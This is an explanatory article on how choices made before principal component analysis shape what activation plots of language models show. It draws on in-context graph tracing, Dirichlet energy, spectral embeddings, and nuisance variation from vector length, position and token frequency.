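# Choosing principal components to reveal known structure in neural network activations

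## What is a principal component, and what is chosen before the plot is drawn?

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that reduces data with many dimensions to a few dimensions while keeping as much of the data's spread as possible. Pearson and Hotelling published the earliest work on it. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) recount in *Principal component analysis* that decades passed before computers made it practical for anything but very small data sets. A neural network turns each word or image it processes into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers cannot view that many dimensions at once, so they use PCA to project the lists onto two directions and plot them as points.

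Researchers often expect a particular shape before they draw the plot. They might expect the days of the week to lie on a ring, in order. In a task called in-context graph tracing, a language model reads a random walk on a grid of unrelated words, and the researcher wants to know whether the model's activations for those words then form a grid too. If the expected shape appears, how strongly it supports the claim that the network represents the structure depends on how the researcher chose the plot, because many other plots could be drawn from the same network.

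### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, and computes a new one using weights fixed during training. An activation is the vector that one layer computes for one position in the input.

In a language model the positions are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer starts by looking up a vector for each token, its embedding, and from then on keeps one running vector at each token position. Every layer makes two additions to it. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward sublayer works on each position by itself. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer $\ell$ as

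$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The running vector $h$ is called the residual stream. Later work credits this view of transformers to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the name to how a layer adds to its input instead of replacing it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the stream at any layer as the sum of the input embeddings and the outputs of every component that has written to it so far. A word's original embedding is therefore still part of the sum at layer 26, unless a layer in between has cancelled it by writing its negative. The same vector also contains the word's position in the text and whatever the model has computed about a graph. An analyst plotting these vectors usually wants to see only one of these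 things, and the others add nuisance variation, which can be large.

The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) follows the common Llama design, with 32 layers and a residual stream vector of 4,096 numbers at each token position. A text of a thousand tokens gives 32,000 vectors, even if the analyst records only one per layer and position.

### From a table of activations to a plot

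Suppose an analyst collects $n$ activations of $d$ numbers each and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $X$. Northeastern University's *Week 4*, a page from a course on the inner workings of language models, gives the usual steps, which are to centre the data, decompose it and project it. Counting the ranking of the components as a separate step gives four steps in total.

1. Centre the data. Subtract from each column its mean, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin. In the matrix form that *Principal Component Analysis and biplots* (2024) uses, $X_c = X - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top X$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones.
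2. Take the singular value decomposition, $X_c = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ and of $V$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ The columns $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of $V$ are directions in activation space.
3. Rank the directions by variance. The variance of the data along $v_k$ is $\lambda_k = \sigma_k^2/(n-1)$, so the decomposition has already put them in order.
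4. Project. For a flat plot, keep two directions and compute $X_c v_1$ and $X_c v_2$. Each activation now has two coordinates.

The principal components are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $S = X_c^\top X_c/(n-1)$. The variance of the data along a unit vector $a$ is $a^\top S a$. Maximising this subject to $a^\top a = 1$ gives $Sa = \lambda a$, so $a$ must be an eigenvector of $S$, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along it. The first principal component (PC1) is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. PC2 is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to PC1, PC3 is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to both, and so on.

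People use "principal component" in two ways. Jolliffe and Cadima reserve it for the data's coordinates along a direction, and find it confusing when people apply it to the direction itself. Shlens (2005), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, applies it to the direction, as do most people who work on neural networks. In that usage, the coordinates are called scores.

The explained variance of component $k$ is its share of the total:

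$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_d}.$$

A plot of PC1 and PC2 retains a share of the variance equal to the sum of their individual shares. It is the best two-dimensional picture of the data in the sense that no other projection onto a plane retains more variance or leaves the projected points closer, in summed squared distance, to the original ones. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so different software may produce mirror images of the same plot. If two components have equal variance, as with a perfectly regular ring, only the plane they span is determined, so the ring may appear rotated by any angle.

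### A plot with 93% of the variance and none of the structure

Suppose activations have three independent coordinates, with variances 9, 4 and 1. The third coordinate encodes the structure under test, which is an ordering of some words. Its value is low for words early in the order and high for words late in the order. The first two coordinates are unrelated to the order.

Because the coordinates are independent, the covariance matrix is diagonal and the principal components are the three axes. The total variance is 14, of which PC1 explains 9/14 (64%), PC2 explains 4/14 (29%), and PC3 explains the remaining 7%. A plot of PC1 against PC2 retains about 93% of the variance but shows none of the ordering, so early and late words are mixed together. The whole order is visible along the PC3 axis in a plot of PC2 against PC3, which retains only 36% of the variance.

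PCA is working correctly here, since it only ranks directions by variance. Shlens states the separate assumption that directions with large variance carry the interesting dynamics and those with small variance carry noise. This assumption suits his example, in which three cameras film a ball on a spring. The recording has six numbers per moment, and the ball's motion along a single direction dominates all six. An analyst has less reason to expect the assumption to hold in a network that adds everything into one stream.

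Some evidence on this comes from image recognition. Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, took a trained image classifier, ResNet-18, projected its activations at nine points onto the first $d$ components, and trained simple classifiers on what was left. In the early layers a linear classifier went on improving as they added components of low variance, right up to the full space, so those components held more than noise. In most of the later layers two or three components were enough for 90% of the best accuracy, though the components needed there explained only 20% to 40% of the variance. A high share is thus no guarantee that a plot contains what matters, and a low share is no proof that it doesn't. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a common cut-off for how much variance to keep, and call it subjective.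 (What an outside classifier can read from activations is also not necessarily what the network itself uses.)

### The choices that come before the components

PCA has no settings to adjust, which Shlens counts as both a strength and a weakness. Given the matrix $X$, the answer is unique and does not depend on who runs the analysis. But two careful people can build quite different matrices from the same network.

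The table shows the range of choices made in the image study and two studies of language models. *ICLR* (short for "In-Context Learning of Representations"), by Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), introduced the graph-tracing task. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, published in ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference with the same abbreviation, examined among other things how activations change with position in a text.

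| Choice | Park and colleagues | ICLR Blogposts, position plots | Harley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Random walks on a grid of words; neighbouring pairs from a ring | Passages from books older than 1919 | Small photographs in ten classes |
| Layer | One at a time, e.g. after layer 26 | Middle layers, pooled | Nine points, one at a time |
| Positions | The most recent 50 tokens | All, including the first | Not applicable |
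| Individual activations or means | One mean per word | One mean per position, over texts and layers | Individual activations |
| Centring and scaling | Main analysis without standardisation | No centring; every vector scaled to length one | Every coordinate to mean 0, standard deviation 1 |
| Components | First two, unless stated otherwise | All 15 pairs of the first six | First $d$, for many values of $d$ |

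Choosing a layer also means choosing which of its vectors to use. The ICLR Blogposts study records six in each transformer block: the two normalised inputs, the raw outputs of attention and feed-forward, and the residual stream after each addition. Pooling "middle" layers requires deciding where the middle starts and ends, and the study describes its own boundaries as somewhat arbitrary. Token position matters because each position can draw only on the text up to that point, so only the last token has access to the entire input. A word near the start of a random walk cannot reflect a graph that the model has barely begun to read, which is why Park and colleagues use a window of 50 recent tokens.

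Omitting centring can change which direction is the first component. Suppose the three-coordinate example had a fourth coordinate that equals 10 for every activation. Ordinary PCA ignores this coordinate because it has no variance. Without centring, PCA ranks directions by average squared value, so the fourth coordinate scores 100 and becomes the first component, on which all the points coincide. The former PC1 becomes PC2. Jolliffe and Cadima report that centred and uncentred analyses often share many of their directions. The numbering can still differ, so "the second component" in one study may be the first in another. The ICLR Blogposts study omitted centring to keep the origin in its place in the plot.

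Scaling can change the ranking of the components. If the third coordinate of the example is multiplied by 4, its variance becomes 16 and the ordering becomes PC1. If all three coordinates are standardised, each has variance 1, and only chance variation in the sample determines which direction comes first. In real models, the pressing problem is vector length. The ICLR Blogposts study found that the activation at the first token of a text is far longer than the others through the middle layers, and a few such vectors can make differences among the rest hard to see in the plot. It therefore dropped the first token in some analyses and scaled all vectors to length one in others. For the position plots, it gives a further reason for scaling, which is that the plots looked nearly identical for one model and slightly clearer for the other. The unscaled versions are in its appendix.

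The choice between individual activations and class means may have the largest effect. A class mean is the average activation over all occurrences of one item, such as every "apple" in the window. Averaging reduces variation within a class, which can reorder the components. Suppose that in the three-coordinate example each word has a fixed place in the order, while the first two coordinates vary at random between occurrences. Averaging over $m$ occurrences divides the first two variances by $m$ and leaves the third unchanged. With three occurrences the variances are 3, 1.33 and 1, so the ordering is still PC3. With ten they are 0.9, 0.4 and 1, so the ordering becomes PC1.

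These numbers are realistic. A random walk visits each node in proportion to its number of neighbours, so on a 4-by-4 grid, a 50-token window contains roughly four occurrences of a word in the middle and two of a word in a corner. Averaging so few occurrences leaves much of the noise, especially for corner words. Averaging also cannot remove nuisance variation that belongs to the word itself, such as its ordinary meaning, because every occurrence shares it.

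Averaging also changes which variance a percentage describes. With ten occurrences per word, the ordering explains 43% of the variance among the means but still only 7% of the variance among activations. A plot of the means may show seven separate points on a ring even if the activations for different words overlap widely. An analyst can also fit the components to one data set and plot another. The ICLR Blogposts study did this in its layer plots, fitting PCA to all activations and then projecting averages. In the example, this would leave the ordering on PC3 however many occurrences were averaged.

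After centring, $n$ class means add up to zero, so the last is fixed once the others are known, and they span at most $n-1$ dimensions. Seven weekday means therefore have at most six principal components, even in a model with 4,096 numbers per activation. The first two must explain at least a third of the variance, and with only three means they explain all of it. A share of 40% is thus unremarkable for seven weekday means, though it would be striking for a thousand separate activations. Jolliffe and Cadima also cite work showing that when a sample is small and the space has many dimensions, the sample's components can be very different from the population's.

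### Exploring, and testing for a structure named in advance

Jolliffe and Cadima say the main uses of PCA are descriptive rather than inferential. Their example is a set of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal, *Kuehneotherium*, with nine measurements per tooth. The first two components explain over 95% of the variance. One turned out to reflect overall size and the other an aspect of shape. The plot shows a compact cluster and a broader group that may belong to a different, unidentified animal. Researchers already thought the sample might contain more than one species, but nobody had predicted where the groups would fall in the plot, so this analysis was exploratory. In exploratory work on network activations, the analyst may likewise try any layer, scaling or pair of components, because the result is an idea that will be checked by other means.

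An analyst who expects the weekdays to form a ring, in order, may instead want the plot to count as evidence for it. That requires that the plot could have come out differently. If she chose PC1 and PC2 of the class means at layer 21 before running the model, a jumble would have counted against her hypothesis, so a ring supports it. If she looked through plots until she found a ring, it is hard to say what would have counted against her hypothesis. Six components give 15 pairs to plot per layer, or 480 plots across 32 layers, before she varies the window or the scaling. The ring she picked may be real, but a reader who sees only that plot cannot judge how surprising it is.

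To judge that, the reader needs to know the selection rule, meaning the procedure used to choose the plotted layer and components. "Always PC1 and PC2" is a clear rule, but it misses a real structure in the three-coordinate example. A rule can also include a search, provided it is described fully enough for someone else to run the search on data that lack the structure and see how often it finds the structure anyway. Methods that build in prior knowledge are acceptable on the same condition. Shlens recommends such methods when part of the structure is known beforehand. For the recorded positions of a person on a Ferris wheel, he would convert to angles before running PCA. Building a circle into an analysis makes it more likely to find one, even in data that do not contain one.

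In practice, people often mix exploration and testing. In the Northeastern University exercise, students start by exploring. They collect 20 to 30 puns and as many ordinary sentences, plot activations from layers 5, 15 and 25, and discuss where the two groups separate best. They then compute the difference between the two class means and check whether it also separates held-out sentences, which is a proper test of that direction. Finally, they decide which layer gives the best direction. If they decide by comparing accuracy on the held-out sentences, they need a fresh set of puns to estimate the chosen direction's accuracy fairly, because they have already used the held-out sentences to choose it.

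## When does a known structure appear in the first two components?

In-context graph tracing suits this question because the researcher invents the structure and so knows in advance what the plot should look like. Park and colleagues place words at random on a graph, which is a set of nodes with links between some of them, such as a grid. They give a language model a long sequence in which consecutive words are neighbours on the graph. The model could not have learned in training to put "apple" beside "bird" and above "house". If its activations for these words form the grid, the arrangement must come from the sequence or from how the analyst processed the activations.

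### Sixteen words on a grid

The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and three graphs: a 4-by-4 square grid of words, a ring of ten words, and a honeycomb of 30 words. On the grid, each word links to the words directly above, below, left and right of it. The input is a random walk that moves from each word to a random neighbour, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". For the ring, the input is a list of randomly drawn pairs of neighbours. The ring's ten words are all fruits and vegetables, but their positions on the ring are unrelated to their meanings.

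At each layer, Park and colleagues run PCA on the class means from the 50 most recent tokens. A single window might miss a word, so they run as many prompts as the graph has nodes and start each from a different node. If the averages pool all sixteen prompts for the grid, as this purpose implies, the mean would include about 33 activations for a corner word and about 67 for a central word. It would therefore be much less noisy than a mean of the handful of activations in a single window.

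In plots of the first two components after layer 26, the grid becomes clearer as the context grows from 200 to 400 to 1,400 tokens. It also becomes clearer in deeper layers. In the ring experiment, "apple" and "orange" are close together at layer 6, as two fruits might be, but almost opposite each other around layer 26, which matches their positions on the ring. Their opposite placement is clearer with more context.

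The grid does not depend on the 50-token window. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts) found it at layer 26 with averages over the last 200 positions. Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, averaged only the last four occurrences of each word and also found it. But when Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on other models in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, the structure formed early and then degraded with more context for some combinations of model and graph.

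Park and colleagues also measured how well the model continues the sequence by adding up the probability it gives to all valid next words. This accuracy rises slowly at first and then steeply, and larger graphs need more context before the steep rise. On the 4-by-4 grid, the ICLR Blogposts replication reached about 0.90 after roughly a thousand tokens, compared with just under 0.2 for guessing evenly among the sixteen words. Park and colleagues compared the rise with two versions of a simple copying rule, one that succeeds once the current word has appeared once before and one that requires two earlier appearances. Neither version matched the model's curve on a 50-word ring or a 25-word grid. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) summarises a separate dispute over whether the model needs the grid-like geometry to make its predictions.

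### Dirichlet energy and the graph Laplacian

A plot can look like a grid to a hopeful eye, so Park and colleagues also compute a number, the Dirichlet energy. It is small when neighbours on the graph have similar activations. Start with a single number $x_i$ for each word, such as its score on PC1. The energy adds up the squared differences across all links:

$$E(x) = \sum_{\text{links } i,j} (x_i - x_j)^2.$$

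Each link contributes $x_i^2 + x_j^2 - 2x_ix_j$. Over the whole graph, $x_i^2$ turns up once for every neighbour that word $i$ has, so

$$E(x) = \sum_i d_i x_i^2 - 2\sum_{\text{links } i,j} x_i x_j = x^\top D x - x^\top A x = x^\top L x.$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of word $i$, and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of these numbers. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two words share a link and a 0 elsewhere. The matrix $L = D - A$ is the graph Laplacian. For whole activations, one adds the energies of all the coordinates, which gives the sum of squared distances between neighbours. (Park and colleagues' definition counts every link in both directions, which doubles the energy. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) includes a factor of ½ that undoes the doubling. The patterns with the least energy are the same either way.)

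PCA picks the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $S$ with the largest eigenvalues. To find low-energy patterns, we instead minimize $x^\top L x$ over unit vectors, which leads to the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the energy of its pattern. The smallest is always zero and belongs to the constant pattern, which gives every word the same number. The next two patterns, $z^{(2)}$ and $z^{(3)}$, change as slowly as possible from neighbour to neighbour. Using them as horizontal and vertical coordinates gives the spectral embedding of the graph, which is often a good drawing of it.

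### A ring of ten words

The ring is simple enough to solve by hand. Number the words 0 to 9 and try the wave $x_i = \cos(\theta i)$ with $\theta = 2\pi k/10$, which completes $k$ cycles on its way round. Every word has two neighbours, so $L$ doubles each value and subtracts the values on either side:

$$2x_i - x_{i-1} - x_{i+1} = 2\cos(\theta i) - 2\cos\theta\cos(\theta i) = (2 - 2\cos\theta)\,x_i.$$

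The wave is therefore an eigenvector, with eigenvalue $2 - 2\cos(2\pi k/10)$. The same steps work for $\sin(\theta i)$ and give the same eigenvalue.

| Cycles round the ring, $k$ | Eigenvalue | Number of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.382 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.382 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.618 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.618 | 2 |
| 5 (alternating signs) | 4 | 1 |

The slowest non-constant patterns are one cycle of a cosine and one cycle of a sine, which both have an energy of 0.382. Plotting one against the other puts the ten words on a circle at steps of 36 degrees. Shifting the wave so that it peaks at word 3, or halfway between words 3 and 4, doesn't change its energy. Low energy therefore determines the plane of the ring but not the axes within it.

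In a real experiment, noise determines which direction in that plane becomes PC1, so it isn't useful to ask what PC1 alone encodes. A plot that includes only one of the two components flattens the ring into a line. If that component is the cosine, for example, words 1 and 9 have the same value, as do 2 and 8, 3 and 7, and 4 and 6.

The square grid also has a tie between its two slowest patterns. One runs from left to right and the other from top to bottom, and both have the eigenvalue $2 - 2\cos(\pi/4) = 0.586$. In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) compared theoretical drawings of the grid with Llama's components. They rotated the theoretical drawings slightly to line them up with Llama's, which is legitimate because of the tie.

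### Measuring energy as the context grows

Raw energy falls if all activations shrink, so Lepori and colleagues divide it by the sum of squared distances over all pairs of words, linked or not. On the 4-by-4 grid, 24 of the 120 pairs are links, so sixteen unrelated points score about 0.2. The lowest possible score is $0.586/16 \approx 0.037$, which requires all the variance among the means to lie in the two slowest patterns. Lepori and colleagues also use a distance correlation, which compares distances between activations with the number of steps between words on the grid. Both measures use every dimension, so the analyst's choice of components cannot affect them.

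Park and colleagues found that normalised energy falls as the context grows and is lowest shortly before accuracy starts to rise steeply. The energy never reaches zero, so the words do not all collapse onto one point. They repeated the measurement after standardising the activations, which makes such a collapse impossible, and saw a similar but noisier trend, especially for the rings.

Park and colleagues also suggest why the structure might become visible at a particular moment. If the links that have appeared so far leave the graph in several separate pieces, any pattern that is constant on each piece has zero energy. Components built from such patterns show which piece a word belongs to, but not how the words within a piece are arranged. The drawing therefore becomes readable only after most of the graph is connected. They compare this loosely to percolation, the sudden appearance of one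 large connected cluster as links fill in at random. The analogy fits the ring better than the grid. Random pairs leave the ring in pieces at first, and connecting all ten words takes about 19 pairs on average. On the grid, a random walk always traces one connected piece, so the only separate pieces are words it hasn't reached yet.

### What the theorem proves

Park and colleagues go further and hypothesise that the model internally runs a process that minimises energy. Their theorem shows what PCA would find if this hypothesis were true.

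Let $H$ be the matrix with one row per word. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure its spread in successive directions. Giving all words the same vector would bring the energy to zero, so the theorem rules this out by requiring $\sigma_k \ge \epsilon_k$, where $\epsilon_1 > \epsilon_2 > \dots > \epsilon_s > 0$ are fixed minimum spreads. If $H$ has the least energy among all matrices that meet these requirements, then the words' scores on its first two principal components are $z^{(2)}$ and $z^{(3)}$, up to scale.

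The proof has four steps.

1. Write $H = U\Sigma V^\top$. The energy splits into $E(H) = \sum_k \sigma_k^2 E(u_k)$, where $u_k$, the $k$-th column of $U$, holds one number per word. $V$ drops out because rotating the activation space changes no distances.
2. No term is negative, so minimising pushes every spread that costs energy down to its required minimum, or to zero if it has none.
3. What remains is $\sum_k \epsilon_k^2 E(u_k)$, with all the $u_k$ perpendicular to one another. The cheapest arrangement gives the largest weight to the pattern with the least energy, so $u_1$ is constant, $u_2 = z^{(2)}$ and $u_3 = z^{(3)}$.
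4. PCA centres the data, which removes the constant pattern. The largest remaining spread belongs to $z^{(2)}$ and the next to $z^{(3)}$.

A two-dimensional drawing needs at least three required spreads, because centring removes one. Because of the ties, a ring or a square grid has many minimisers, which share a plane but have different axes. Since $\epsilon_2$ is larger than $\epsilon_3$, each minimiser stretches the ring into an ellipse, whose long axis can point in any direction in the plane.

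The theorem assumes the minimum spreads to keep the problem from having a trivial answer, and doesn't derive them from anything in a transformer. More importantly, it shows that minimising energy produces a spectral drawing, but not that a spectral drawing implies minimised energy. Other processes could produce the same drawing, so finding it in Llama's activations does not establish that the model minimised anything. A fall in energy doesn't establish this either. Yang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original experiment, object that the hypothesis doesn't explain why a model would minimise energy. They add that a process that minimises energy could easily reach zero, and the model doesn't.

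### How closely the components match the spectral embedding

Park and colleagues compared each component's scores with the corresponding eigenvector by taking the absolute cosine between them. A value of 1 means the two have the same pattern up to sign.

| Graph | Layer | PC1 and $z^{(2)}$ | PC2 and $z^{(3)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Last | 0.950 | 0.954 |
| Ring | 10 | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Hexagonal lattice | Last | 0.745 | 0.755 |

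All six values are high compared with the average absolute cosine of about 0.15 for two unrelated patterns over 30 words. The ring's values are somewhat weaker evidence because Park and colleagues took them from layer 10, an earlier layer where they had already observed the ring.

The ties make these scores hard to interpret. A perfect copy of the grid would score 0.95 on both axes if it were rotated by 18 degrees within its plane, and 0.71 if it were rotated by 45 degrees. Park and colleagues do not report how they chose the axes of the tied eigenvectors. The hexagonal lattice's score of 0.75 might mean that only 56% of each component's pattern lies along its eigenvector and the rest is something else. If the lattice's two slowest patterns nearly tie, the score could also come from a good copy of the lattice rotated by about 41 degrees.

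*Spectral Journey* (2025), on transformers that predict shortest paths, compares the distances between all pairs of items in the space of the first 20 components with their distances in a 20-dimensional spectral embedding. Rotating either set of points leaves its distances unchanged, so only a real mismatch lowers the score.

### How averaging neighbours produces the same picture

Repeated averaging can produce a spectral drawing without explicitly minimising energy. Suppose each word in the ring of ten starts with a random vector, and each round replaces every word's vector with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour's. A wave with $k$ cycles keeps its shape but is multiplied by $(1 + \cos(36°k))/2$ in each round, which is 0.905 for one cycle, 0.655 for two and 0 for five. At the start, the one-cycle pair holds about 22% of the variance among the words, like any other pair. It holds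 about 60% after one round and about 96% after five, when plotting the first two components gives a ring. The normalised energy also falls. The ICLR Blogposts replication got a recognisable grid from random vectors after a single round of averaging.

Yang and colleagues argue that something similar happens inside the model in two ways. As the context grows, all the activations for one word at a given layer converge to a single vector that depends only on the word. From layer to layer, attention then mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours. They prove that, with long enough context and enough layers, the fast-changing patterns become negligible relative to the slow ones. This would explain why depth matters in the plots. Park and colleagues placed the words at random, so differences in ordinary meaning are spread over fast and slow patterns, and averaging removes most of those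 differences. It doesn't always remove enough, however, and weekdays in a shuffled order keep their calendar ring in the first two components.

The proof assumes that each position attends only to earlier occurrences of the same word, to the word's neighbours, to all words in proportion to their frequency, or to the first token. Yang and colleagues report that these four kinds of attention cover over 70% of the attention connections in real models. Their main analysis also leaves out residual connections and assumes that the feed-forward sublayers do not amplify fast patterns enough to cancel the effect. They find evidence for the theory in Llama-3.1-8B, where overall energy falls across layers while energy in the slowest patterns rises. The same happens in the averaging example if one rescales the vectors to constant total length after each round.

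They also predicted that the model would ignore occasional errors in the walk. When 1% of the steps jumped to a random word, the model's predictions eventually followed only valid links. This is weaker support, because counting which words usually follow which would give the same result when errors are that rare.

Spectral drawings also appear when a network learns a graph during training instead of from its context. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) finds them in Node2Vec, an older method that learns one vector per node, and in a less tidy form in transformers. Accurate prediction could also produce low energy. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* derives this result under certain conditions, but for a graph that links contexts with similar continuations. The result does not explain the grid. If the grid's nodes are coloured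 like a chessboard, every link joins a black node to a white one, so two neighbours never share a valid next word. Good prediction would instead draw together words two steps apart.

In all these accounts, the default plot of PC1 and PC2 shows the graph when the class means vary more along the graph's two slowest patterns than along anything else, such as the words' ordinary meanings.

### Why the grid is wider in the middle

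Park and colleagues noticed that Llama's grid is wide in its central region and narrow towards the edges. They attribute this to the walk visiting the central words more often.

Part of the unevenness comes from the spectral embedding. On a 4-by-4 grid, the slowest pattern places the four columns at −0.92, −0.38, 0.38 and 0.92, so the middle gap is about 40% wider than the outer ones. A model that copied the spectral drawing perfectly would show the same uneven spacing even if the walk visited all words equally often.

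The rest is a bend in the outline, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the averaging. In their theory, attention weights each neighbour by how often it occurs, so the model in effect uses a reweighted graph whose slow patterns differ slightly from the original's. For the 4-by-4 grid, the slowest patterns of this weighted averaging make the two middle rows about 6% wider than the top and bottom rows, while the ordinary spectral embedding makes all four equally wide. Yang and colleagues present this as the true cause, in place of visit frequency, but the two explanations are closer than that suggests because the weights are themselves visit frequencies.

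## Why can the structure lie in later components?

PCA ranks components by variance alone. Variance doesn't measure how closely a component tracks the structure under test or how much the model's output depends on that component. In the earlier three-coordinate example, two larger sources of variation pushed the structure to PC3. A single larger source can push a ring into PC2 and PC3, where Park and colleagues found one in the small model Llama-3.2-1B.

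Whether a low-variance component is useful also depends on the classifier that uses it. In the early layers of the network that Harley and colleagues studied, these components helped a linear classifier but not one that labels an image by its ten nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour classifier did best with about 100 components and became much worse as more were added.

### A clock in front of the calendar

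Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours and all seven days, and recorded the activation at the day's name. PC1 mostly encodes the hour, and 99% of its variance lies between hours. The weekday ring is in PC2 and PC3, where 96% of the variance lies between days. A plot of only the first two components would flatten the ring into a line.

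Time of day comes first here because the researchers varied it. If every sentence had used the same time, it would have had no variance. Each day appears with the same 22 hours, so averaging the activations for each day should cancel most of the variation due to time of day and move the ring up to PC1 and PC2.

Just as time of day is nuisance variation for a question about weekdays, the weekday ring is nuisance variation for a question about hours. Gupta and colleagues also changed activations in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and looked at the hour the model predicted next. Moving the activation along the ring had almost no effect on the predicted hour. They then took the difference between activations for late and early times and kept only the part that lies outside the ring. Moving the activation equally far in that direction shifted the predicted hour by one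 to two hours.

PCA separates the clock and the calendar cleanly because they are nearly perpendicular, with an angle of 88° between the main clock axis and the plane of the ring. It blends sources that meet at smaller angles. For example, if a nuisance source with variance 9 and a structure with variance 1 lie at 45° to each other, PC1 captures about 55% of the structure's variance. That share makes up only 6% of PC1's variance. PC2 captures the remaining 45%, so no later component contains the whole structure.

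### Long vectors and large coordinates

Differences in vector length can account for almost all of the variation along PC1. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave 85 short statements to the model Gemma 3 4B, some coherent and others contradictory, paradoxical or undecided, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. At layer 12, PC1 explained 92.2% of the variance, and its scores correlated with vector length at 0.99995. After Lee scaled every vector to length one, PC1's share fell to 26.1%.

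Activations at one layer often point in roughly the same direction, so differences in their length spread the points out along that direction. Suppose the lengths have a standard deviation of 10, while the structure moves the points at right angles to that direction with a standard deviation of 3. The variances are 100 and 9, so PC1 reflects length and accounts for 92% of the total variance, while the structure lies in a later component. Scaling the vectors to length one removes the variation in length but keeps the structure.

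Lee's results also show that a high percentage of explained variance can be a poor guide to the structure in the activations. The first two components explained 94.3% of the variance at layer 12 and 74.4% at layer 18. Yet a linear classifier that used the whole activation separated coherent from incoherent statements better at layer 18, with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 compared with 0.69 at layer 12 (chance is 0.5). These accuracies are rough because the statements came from only 17 underlying cases. Even at layer 18, the plot of the first two components did not show the four kinds of statement as separate clusters.

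A similar size effect occurs in data other than activations. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) described each token by 16 numbers, one per attention head, that measure how much the head promotes or suppresses that token. PC1 explained 95% of the variance at the end of training and followed the average of the 16 numbers. PC2 explained at most the remaining 5%, but it separated repeated phrases, which certain heads specialise in continuing, from other text.

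When a plot pools several layers, vector length can separate them. The ICLR Blogposts study of activation plots found that vectors grow longer from layer to layer and that, unless this is corrected, the long vectors of late layers overpower all other variation. The study also found very long vectors at the first token of a text. In the LLaMa model it tested, these don't depend on the special marker that normally opens a text, since most tokens in the vocabulary get a very long vector when they come first. The study credits the discovery of these very long vectors to Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, and adds that they can act as a bias term, a constant that the model adds whatever the input.

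A few very large coordinates can have the same effect as a few very long vectors. If one coordinate out of 4,096 has a variance of 10,000 and each of the others has a variance of 1, PC1 is essentially that coordinate and explains 71% of the total variance. The analyst can recognise this by checking whether nearly all of PC1's weight is on one coordinate.

### Position and frequency

Token position occupies more components in some models than in others. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and these vectors form a kind of helix. When the ICLR Blogposts study plotted all 15 pairs of the first six components, position formed a clear pattern in every plot, so skipping PC1 would not avoid it. LLaMa instead encodes position inside its attention sublayers, and the pattern appears only in plots of the earlier components. Both sets of plots used activations averaged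 over texts, which removes most of the variation due to content, so position would rank lower in a PCA of individual activations.

Token frequency matters in graph tracing because a random walk visits some words more often than others. On the 4-by-4 grid, a component for frequency would place the four corner words at one end and the four central words at the other. That pattern is uncorrelated with the two slow patterns that reproduce the grid's layout, so a strong frequency effect would appear as a separate component and could move one of those two patterns to PC3. The noise in a corner word's mean also has twice the variance of the noise in a central word's mean, so a component may mainly separate one badly estimated corner word from the rest.

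### Checking what the first component encodes

Most of these sources are easy to check for. The analyst needs to refit the components after removing each source, because each removal changes the ranking of the remaining components.

| Suspected source | Check | Remedy | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector length | Correlate PC1 scores with length | Scale vectors to length one | Loses anything the model stores in the length |
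| First token or other outliers | Look for a few points far from the rest | Drop them | Loses any structure specific to those positions |
| Token position | Correlate scores with position | Subtract the mean for each position | May remove structure that builds up over the text |
| Token frequency | Correlate scores with word counts | Average equally many occurrences per word | Makes the means of common words noisier |
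| A few large coordinates | Inspect the weights in PC1 | Omit or standardise those coordinates | Omitting loses what they encode |
| Earlier-learned meaning | Compare with the same words in ordinary text | Use unrelated words, or subtract each word's ordinary mean | Can remove part of the new structure if the two overlap |

Lee's correlation of 0.99995 leaves almost none of PC1's variance unexplained, whereas a correlation of 0.6 would explain only 36% of it. Each remedy is also another choice that the selection rule should include.

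### Weekdays in a shuffled order

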